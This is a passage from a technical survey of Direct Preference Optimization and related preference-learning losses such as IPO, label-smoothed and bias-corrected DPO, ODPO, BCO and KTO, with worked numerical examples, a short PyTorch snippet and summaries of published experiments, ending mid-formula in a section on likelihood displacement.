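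With β = 10, θ ends near 0.1 and the average score drops from 1 to about 0.97. Maximising the reinforcement learning objective with the true scores would instead give θ of about −0.05 and make the best response more likely. The failure occurs even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The example is extreme, with one parameter and very lopsided comparisons. It proves that DPO can fail in this way, but does not show how often it does in models with billions of parameters.

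### A worked pair

Take a single preference pair with β = 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −44 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The predicted probability that the preferred response wins is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Training has therefore reduced the loss on this pair by 0.139.

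In Python, with the PyTorch library, the calculation takes three lines:

```python
policy_gap = policy_logp_w - policy_logp_l            # -40 - (-45) = 5
ref_gap = ref_logp_w - ref_logp_l                     # -42 - (-44) = 2
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - ref_gap))   # 0.554
```

The code subtracts in a different order from the formula, but the result is the same. The function `logsigmoid` computes log σ in one step, because σ of a very negative margin would round to zero, which has no finite logarithm. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, this loss is the default for DPO in TRL, a library for training language models.

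In SLiC-HF, the hinge loss for the same pair is zero, because the policy's log-probabilities are 5 apart and the required lead is only 1. The comparison therefore has no further effect on training. In DPO the pair still affects training, because the reference model already favoured the preferred response by 2 and only the additional 3 counts. The developers of PyTorch describe DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as close to a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores examples it already gets right by a wide enough margin.

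DPO also needs less memory than PPO, an estimated 140 GB instead of 280 GB, because it uses only the policy and the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory. Lambert estimates that this saves about half of peak memory. By the 140 GB estimate, it would save only a tenth, because most of that memory holds the gradients and other quantities needed to update the policy.

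### The gradient

Let u be the margin. As with a reward model, the slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(u)), or −σ(−u). The reference model is fixed, so its terms vanish when one differentiates the margin with respect to the policy's parameters:

∇u = β ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) )

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

∇loss = −β σ(−u) ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) )

A training step moves against the gradient, in the direction of the bracket, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The weight σ(−u) determines how much the pair contributes. It is the probability of the wrong outcome under the policy's implicit rewards, and it equals 0.5 for every pair at the start of training and 0.426 for the worked pair. A pair that the implicit rewards order wrongly by 3 has a weight of 0.953, about 20 times the 0.047 for a pair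 ordered correctly by 3. The formula in the DPO paper's main text has the two responses in the correct order inside σ, but an appendix swaps them, which would reverse this pattern.

Like the policy gradient, this formula multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a number. DPO computes that number from the margin of a stored pair, so training involves no sampling.

The coefficient β affects how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. A predicted preference of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.2, so the policy must widen the gap between the two log-probabilities by 22 if β is 0.1, but only by 4.4 if β is 0.5. With a larger β, the weight shrinks after a smaller change, and the policy stays closer to the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, contrasts this with online reinforcement learning, where the penalty applies to each new sample and some runs adjust its strength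 during training. In DPO, the data and the chosen β fix the target from the start.

### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without the weight, using a baseline they call unlikelihood. It maximises

log π(y_w | x) − α log π(y_l | x)

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, each pair pushes the policy in exactly the same direction as in DPO, but the push never weakens. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective can keep improving forever as the dispreferred response becomes less and less likely. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes any restraint on how far the policy drifts.

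On Reddit posts, this baseline produced summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used it only in their simplest experiment and left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

The baseline's name comes from a method designed to prevent repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the short word sequences in their language model's continuations were repeats when it always chose the likeliest next token, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy was an extra loss on tokens the model should avoid, such as words that had already appeared:

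loss = −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token

This loss can't fall below zero. Its slope with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the gradient becomes small once the token is unlikely. The 2023 baseline lacks this limit, so its failure is not evidence against the original method.

The brake would not transfer easily to whole responses, however. The dispreferred response in the worked pair has a probability of about 3 × 10^−20, so the slope would be practically zero from the start. DPO avoids this problem because its weight depends on how much the probability has changed relative to the reference model, not on its absolute size.

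### Predicted preference and the probability of generation

DPO uses the same network to predict preferences and to write text, so it is easy to confuse two kinds of probability. In the worked pair, the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the first response is 0.574. The probability that the policy would generate that response is e^(−40), or about 4 × 10^−18. The policy is 148 times as likely to generate the preferred response as the dispreferred one. If it had to produce one of the two, it would produce the preferred one with probability 0.993.

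The two kinds of probability can rank the responses in opposite orders. Suppose the preferred response has log-probability −50 under the policy and −54 under the reference model, and the dispreferred one has −44 and −42. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437, lower than for the first pair. Yet the policy is about 400 times as likely to generate the dispreferred response as the preferred one.

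This is not simply a sign of incomplete training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the ratio that a perfectly trained policy would reach. If a fraction f of judges prefer y_w, then

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = ( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) × ( f / (1 − f) )^(1/β)

With f = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the second factor is about 4,800. In the second pair, the reference model was e^12, or about 163,000, times as likely to generate the dispreferred response as the preferred one, so even the best policy would generate the dispreferred response about 34 times as often as the preferred one.

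Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, regard this as a flaw in the derivation. They argue that substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model assumes that this policy favours the response people prefer, and that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives when it does not. The substitution does not depend on that assumption, because it is an identity that holds for any reward and any reference model, and the formula from Chen and colleagues describes the optimum of both methods. Yang and colleagues are right about the practical danger, though, because the loss can fall steadily while the policy still favours the worse response. The optimum of PPO's objective can also favour the worse response.

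Chen and colleagues measured how often tuned models give the preferred response the higher probability. Across several common data sets, most of the models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. On one validation set, the DPO-trained models Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B both did so for 42%. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability, but adjusting for length raised the figures only to 54% and 53%. Without the adjustment, perfect optimisation would have given about 99% at the median of the β values they considered.

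The reference models' starting preferences therefore explain little of the shortfall at the optimum, so most of it must come from training that stops well short of the optimum or does not carry over to new pairs. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the order of two responses that the reference model ranks wrongly. They don't recommend this kind of accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. Developers usually see a different "accuracy" during DPO training, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The second pair above counts as correct by that measure.

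Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that a language model can learn to rank responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on pairs in which only the preferred response was such a route. On new networks, the model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, but the model generated no correct routes when asked, even for networks in the training data.

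They also prove that this can happen in general. The implicit reward can separate all correct responses from incorrect ones by a margin δ without the total probability of the correct responses rising by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the correct responses start with a combined probability of 10^−20, they can still be too unlikely to appear in practice.

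The implicit reward also differs from a separate reward model in what it learns. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same data and loss. The separate reward models were usually more accurate when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, while the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens. Raising the probability of one sentence does not necessarily raise that of another sentence with the same meaning, and may lower it. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the text, which can be similar for both sentences. The theorem about generality covers which rewards a policy can represent, but not which of them training will find.

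### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. The first was to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews with positive text. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to turn each group of four into six preference pairs.

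"Direct Preference Optimization" reported 22 training runs across the methods, with four values of β for DPO and four target KL divergences for PPO. It evaluated each policy every 100 steps and plotted each method's average reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's.

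The two methods share an objective, so with perfect optimisation PPO would have reached the same curve as DPO. PPO fell short even with the true scores, where errors in a reward model cannot be the cause, which suggests that the problem lay in the optimisation. The setting also suited DPO unusually well, because the pairs came from the model that DPO then trained and the classifier's preferences were consistent, unlike those of human judges.

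The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on summaries from a different, similarly trained model. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 then judged their summaries against ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers barely tuned β for DPO, so these results may understate how well it can perform.

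They also asked volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare DPO's summaries directly with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The standard error is about 3 points, or slightly more because most comparisons had two judges. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The result of this comparison depended on the prompt given to GPT-4. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time. When also asked to consider conciseness, it preferred them 54% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those of people. On individual comparisons, people agreed with GPT-4 67% of the time under that prompt and with one another 65% of the time.

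To test the summarisation models on unfamiliar text, the researchers gave them news articles from the CNN/DailyMail data set. Both models usually lost to the data set's own summaries in comparisons judged by GPT-4, but DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels.

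The third task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's data set on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each conversation ends with two responses, one of which a person preferred. No suitable starting model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses alone. They then applied DPO and used GPT-4 to compare the model's responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

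DPO was the only computationally practical method that improved on those responses. It did about as well as, or better than, sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for normal use. The researchers used this best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO, because the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than the untuned Pythia.

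One example in the paper shows the weakness of both the data and the judge, GPT-4. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred response in the data set was 11, which GPT-4 chose and called correct.

Later researchers compared DPO with PPO at larger scales, but the evidence in 2023 covered only models with up to 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in the dialogue results late in training. They suggested that it might be over-optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues had seen when they optimised a policy too strongly against a reward model, but they left the question open.

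## Certain, noisy and unpaired labels, from late 2023

The DPO loss treats each label as one observation of judges who sometimes disagree. Many labels do not fit that description. Some preferences have no exceptions, some are much stronger than others, and some labels are wrong. Users also often rate the only response they see. From late 2023, researchers proposed a different loss for each of these cases.

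### Preferences without exceptions

Let h be the log-ratio difference, which is the margin m before multiplication by β, so that m = βh. If a fraction f of the labels for a pair favour y_w, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest at

h = (1/β) log( f / (1 − f) )

When f is below 1, this value is finite, and a larger β brings it closer to zero. When f = 1, the logarithm is infinite and no value of β makes h finite. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the dispreferred response goes to zero.

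Azar, Rowland and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (October 2023). They point out that labels can all agree even when judges' opinions differ. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement.

They tested the argument on bandit problems, which have a few fixed options and no prompt. In one, the policy chose among three responses, the reference model gave each the same probability, and the data contained one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on A at every value of β they tried. DPO also drives to zero the probability of any response that loses all its comparisons. This follows from the loss, although the data set printed for their second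 experiment can't show it, because it contains one win each for two responses and nothing about the third. The effect on losing responses may matter more in practice, because in a large space of responses many appear only once.

### A squared loss with a finite target

To find the source of the problem, Azar and colleagues wrote a more general objective, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus the usual KL penalty. Here y′ comes from the same source as the training responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds gives the same optimal policy as DPO and reinforcement learning. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a response's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 increases them about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

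Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ to the probability itself. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y beats a response from the data source) / β )

The probability in the exponent never exceeds 1, so β keeps its effect even when preferences have no exceptions. To train on labelled pairs, IPO uses each pair in both orders. In one order the target for h is 1/β, and in the other it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between these targets, which gives, up to a constant,

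loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. If h exceeds 5, the gradient reverses and pulls the policy back. The target margin βh is 1/2 for any β.

If several judges label the same pair, the best IPO margin is (2f − 1)/2. Considering each pair on its own, the two losses have these optima:

| Share of labels for the preferred response | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
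| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one is always preferred. IPO's best policy then produces the preferred response with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's best policy produces it with probability 1 at all three values of β.

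Chen and colleagues show that a policy can reach IPO's finite target on a pair, with zero loss, and still rank the pair wrongly. This happens if the dispreferred response's log-probability under the reference model exceeds the preferred response's by more than 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the dispreferred response must be more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. The target also concerns only the difference between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO therefore keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to its reference value, but not the probability of either one. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandit problems and left language models to later work.

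### Why a separate reward model may be less exposed

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same loss, so when one output is always preferred to another, their best scores are also infinitely far apart. Azar and colleagues prove that if the reward-model loss has a finite minimum, DPO and reinforcement learning with that reward have the same optimal policy, even if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any advantage of a separate reward model must therefore come from not reaching the optimum.

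Their explanation is that reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularise them, and training ends while the scores are still finite. If the scores of two responses end up 3 apart and β = 0.1, the best policy for those scores has h = 30, which is large but finite, and a higher β still reduces it. Training the policy for longer then doesn't change the target. DPO has no separate reward model stage, so further training on the pairs keeps moving the target. Developers can also stop DPO early, so the difference is one of degree.

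*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) first trains a reward model, then fits the policy to it without reinforcement learning. It uses squared error to make the difference between two responses' implicit rewards match the difference between their reward-model scores. The targets are therefore finite and specific to each pair, and the method can use unlabelled responses, but the reward model's mistakes carry over to the policy.

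### Wrong labels

Treating a label as certain is a particular problem when the label is wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, counting both ambiguous preferences and mistakes. It also cites a study in which 10% more noise reduced DPO's win rate by 30%.

A simple remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed for DPO in a 2023 note. It treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

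loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The slope of the first term with respect to m is −(1 − ε)(1 − σ(m)), and that of the second is εσ(m). They add up to

σ(m) − (1 − ε)

which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, or

m = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

For ε = 0.1 the best margin is log 9, or 2.20, and the gradient reverses above it. At β = 0.1, this margin corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 22, more than four times IPO's target of 5. Smoothing also solves the problem of certain preferences, because it gives every pair a finite best margin.

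Christiano and colleagues started from the same assumption in 2017 but put the error rate inside the logarithm. Their loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a pair with one label still has no finite optimal margin.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing does not undo the effect of noise. Random flips already pull the observed frequencies towards one half, and smoothing pulls the predictions further in the same direction. They propose a loss that reverses the effect:

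loss = −[ (1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term now has the opposite sign. Averaged over random flips at rate ε, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the first response, and 20% of their labels are then flipped at random. The share of labels favouring that response falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With many labels, and with ε set to the true rate of 0.2, the three losses lead to these predictions:

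| Loss | Predicted probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Label-smoothed | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The correction works on average, but it makes training worse on a pair with a single label. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m). Smoothing subtracts ε from this weight, while the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1 and 2 for ε = 0.4. The corrected weight therefore stays above zero by at least this amount however large the margin grows, and the loss on such a pair falls without limit, as it did with the unlikelihood baseline of Rafailov and colleagues. If the label is wrong, the correction also pushes the model in the wrong direction more strongly than DPO does, and the method relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh this. The theoretical guarantee assumes bounded parameters, which rules out infinite margins,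 and it requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as clean data would, or 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

In the main experiment, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews positively from 10,000 pairs, and Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier supplied both the true labels and the final scores. After 1,000 steps, or about 1.6 passes through the data, the mean scores were:

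| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| Bias-corrected DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

IPO came last, so its finite target did not protect it against wrong labels. Smoothing did worse than plain DPO, perhaps because it left little to learn from. If ε was set to the true rate of 0.4, the best smoothed prediction for a pair with a clear-cut preference would be only 0.52 over many noisy labels.

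The same experiment also tests whether a separate reward model helps. PPO scored 0.78 on the noisy labels, below DPO. Smoothing the reward model's loss raised the score to 0.87, and correcting the loss raised it to 0.94. PPO did not show the advantage that Azar and colleagues expected from a separate reward model, but the experiment used randomly flipped labels rather than certain preferences, and PPO ran for only one pass.

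Nobody knows the true error rate in Anthropic's dialogue data, so the researchers tried four values of ε and kept 0.1, which worked best for the corrected loss. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51% for the corrected loss, 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. The corrected loss's lead over DPO is modest, and the choice of ε favoured it.

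All of this assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but real mistakes are probably more common on difficult pairs and among careless judges. *RE-PO*, a 2026 method, drops that assumption. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also found DPO vulnerable to flipped labels, and added a second coefficient that changes how much each pair counts in training.

### Strong and weak preferences

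A single label records which response won but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, strength would show up as the share of judges who agree, and one label can't reveal that. Where scores for the two responses exist, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the margin:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ)

Meta's Llama 2 team had made the same change to a reward model. The method, ODPO, usually sets the offset Δ to the logarithm of the difference between the two scores. If the scores differ by 2, Δ is 0.69, and the pair's initial weight in the gradient rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If they differ by 0.1, Δ is −2.3 and the weight drops to 0.09. The logarithm therefore raises the margin required for strong preferences and nearly removes weak ones from the start of training. But the offset only shifts the logistic curve, so the best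 margin for a pair with one label is still infinite.

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on sentiment, toxicity and summarization. For sentiment, they trained GPT-2-large with 14 values of β and two random seeds, and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. All of these runs used ODPO with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500 pairs. For toxicity, they used a 2.7-billion-parameter model. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely improved on the starting model, while ODPO cut toxicity almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up.

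Part of this advantage comes from extra information, because ODPO used the classifier's scores while DPO used only which response scored higher. The gain was less clear on summaries, where the offsets came from human ratings on a seven-point scale. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly different from 50%.

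### Single responses marked good or bad

Users of a deployed model often click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Ordinary binary classification can train a model on these labels, using the implicit reward r as the score. The loss is −log σ(r) for a good response and −log σ(−r) for a bad one. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) prove in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that this loss is always greater than the DPO loss on the same responses.

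For a preferred response with implicit reward r_w and a dispreferred one with r_l, let a = r_w and b = −r_l, so that the margin is a + b. Since −log σ(a) = log(1 + e^(−a)), the two classification losses add up to

log[ (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) ] = log[ 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b) ]

The DPO loss is log[1 + e^(−(a+b))]. The last two terms in the classification loss are positive, so the classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. For the worked pair in the previous section, with implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, the classification loss is 1.24 and the DPO loss is 0.55.

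The classification loss can be too loose an upper bound on the DPO loss to be useful. If the implicit rewards are 5 for the good response and 3 for the bad one, the DPO loss is only 0.13, because the good response leads by a margin of 2. The classification loss is 3.06, almost all of it because the bad response has a positive reward. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a constant δ from every reward. This leaves the margin unchanged, so the bound still holds, and the gap between the two losses is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. With δ = 4, the classification loss in this example drops to 0.63. When the good and bad responses have different prompts, they don't form pairs, so the method sets δ to the midpoint between the average reward of good responses and that of bad ones.

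The objective needs δ because the term β log Z(x) no longer cancels when responses are classified individually. That term varies from prompt to prompt, so δ, a single constant, cannot match it.

In unpaired data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses may also come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will be on writing and most thumbs-down labels on code. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) estimates the probability p that each prompt comes from the thumbs-up data and weights thumbs-down responses by p/(1 − p). A thumbs-down response gets a weight of 4 if p is 0.8 and 0.25 if p is 0.2.

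Jung and colleagues first tested the loss on paired data, with models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Plain classification did worse than DPO. Adding δ raised the win rate in all four combinations of data set and model, and beat DPO in two of them. For a more realistic test, they built three data sets from the outputs of three models, treating a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. They report that the full method worked best on these data sets.

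Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) came slightly earlier and takes a different approach. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, an account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily. *SLIME* (2026) writes the resulting loss as

λ_D ( 1 − σ(β(s − z)) ) for a good response

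λ_U σ(β(s − z)) for a bad response

where s is the implicit reward divided by β. The reference point z is effectively the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which training estimates by matching prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for having many more labels of one kind.

The KTO loss has no logarithm, so its slope is largest for responses near the reference point and almost zero for those far on the wrong side. If a good response has β(s − z) = −5, the slope of the logarithmic loss has magnitude 0.993, close to its maximum, while the slope of the KTO loss with λ_D = 1 has magnitude 0.007. This small slope protects KTO against wrong labels, but it also means that correct labels on difficult examples have little effect.

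Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or exceeded DPO, even though the split discards the information about which responses belong together. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. But when Jung and colleagues tested both methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. The two groups used different models and data mixtures. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no loss of this kind is best in every setting.

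### One family of losses

Several of these methods differ only in the function they apply to the margin. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write the loss as f(m), where m is the margin, and take f from the literature on binary classification. The table's third column gives the margin that minimizes the loss for a pair with one label, and the last column gives the size of the loss's slope for a wrongly ordered pair with a margin of −5.

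| Loss | f(m) | Best margin | Slope at m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | infinite | 0.99 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 or more | 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 1 | 12 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | 1 or more | 12 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | infinite | 148 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^m)² | infinite | 0.01 |

The squared loss here has a target margin of 1 instead of IPO's 1/2, which is equivalent to rescaling β. Unlike the original SLiC-HF, the hinge loss here uses log-probabilities relative to the reference model and has no supervised term. The last two columns are largely independent. The squared loss handles certain preferences well but gives wrong labels a lot of influence, and the Savage loss does the opposite.

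Tang and colleagues prove that DPO's central step works for any such loss function. The policy that minimises the loss is also the best policy, under the KL penalty, for the reward that minimises the same loss. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require cross-entropy, but the choice of loss determines what the reward means. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logistic loss recovers its scores up to a constant. The squared loss recovers each response's average chance of beating another response from the data.

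The losses are also more alike than the table suggests. Training starts at m = 0, and near that point any smooth f is close to

f(0) + f′(0) m + f″(0) m² / 2

The first-order term favors a larger margin, and the second-order term limits it. Their relative strength depends on |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. Early in training, DPO with β = 0.2 should therefore behave much like the squared loss with β = 0.1.

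To test whether the choice of loss matters in practice, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models for 20,000 steps with all six losses and a range of β values. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth for quality. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Peak quality was similar across losses and occurred at similar KL divergences, but the two squared losses reached it at a β of about 1 and the others mostly at around 10. In a second evaluation, which used PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more.

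Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO beat SLiC, significantly so for models with 13 billion parameters or more. But they used the original SLiC, which includes a supervised term and compares outputs without a reference model, so the losses differed in more than the shape of the function. The loss can also matter when many labels are wrong, as with the noisy film reviews, where scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the shape matters little when labels are fairly clean and β is well chosen, though they come from a single task.

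Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the margin rather than the function applied to it. *AMaPO* (2025) describes IPO, SLiC, ODPO and KTO as different ways of setting a margin, and proposes a margin that adapts during training. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as a soft version of a hinge loss in which the preferred response's required lead in log-probability is its lead under the reference model. If the reference model favoured the dispreferred response, the required lead is negative. They add a constraint that prevents this, and report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

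*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses DPO, IPO and SLiC together after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to real training than the infinite margins of the theory. In their analysis, how fast performance on new pairs declines with noise depends on the type and rate of noise, the distribution of the preference data and the number of samples.

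## What a low loss leaves undetermined, 2024 to 2026

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin, so it constrains the difference between two log-probabilities but not their levels. Take the worked pair from the section on DPO, with β = 0.1, and compare two policies that fit it equally well:

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred response | −42 | −40 | −50 |
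| Log-probability of the dispreferred response | −44 | −45 | −55 |
| Implicit reward of the preferred response | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Implicit reward of the dispreferred response | 0 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

Policy B makes the preferred response about 3,000 times less likely than the reference model does, and the dispreferred response about 60,000 times less likely, yet it has the same loss as policy A from the earlier example. IPO and the other losses that depend only on the margin also give the two policies equal losses. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, the probability removed from these two responses goes to others, and the loss on this pair does not depend on which responses receive it.

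The average log-probability of preferred responses often falls while the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell throughout training in a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

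### Why the preferred response falls

The DPO gradient pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the dispreferred one's down with equal force. If training could adjust each log-probability separately, the preferred response would always rise. But both depend on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those parameters. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to

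preferred: |g_w|² − g_w·g_l

dispreferred: g_w·g_l − |g_l|²

The difference between these changes is |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative, so a small step does not lower the margin. But the log-probability of the preferred response still falls whenever g_w·g_l is larger than |g_w|². For example, in a two-parameter model with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −1 and that of the dispreferred response by −3, so the margin increases by 2.

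An obvious reason for the two responses to have similar gradients is that they share text. Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, such as two solutions that differ in one digit. Words before the first difference have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel out of the margin and the loss does nothing directly to keep them likely. After the difference, the same words follow slightly different text, which the network represents similarly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ACPO* how, in models that answer questions about images, lowering the probability of a dispreferred response also lowers that of correct words it shares with the preferred one.

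Edit distance turned out to be a poor predictor, however. Razin and colleagues derived a different measure from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these vectors over the two responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

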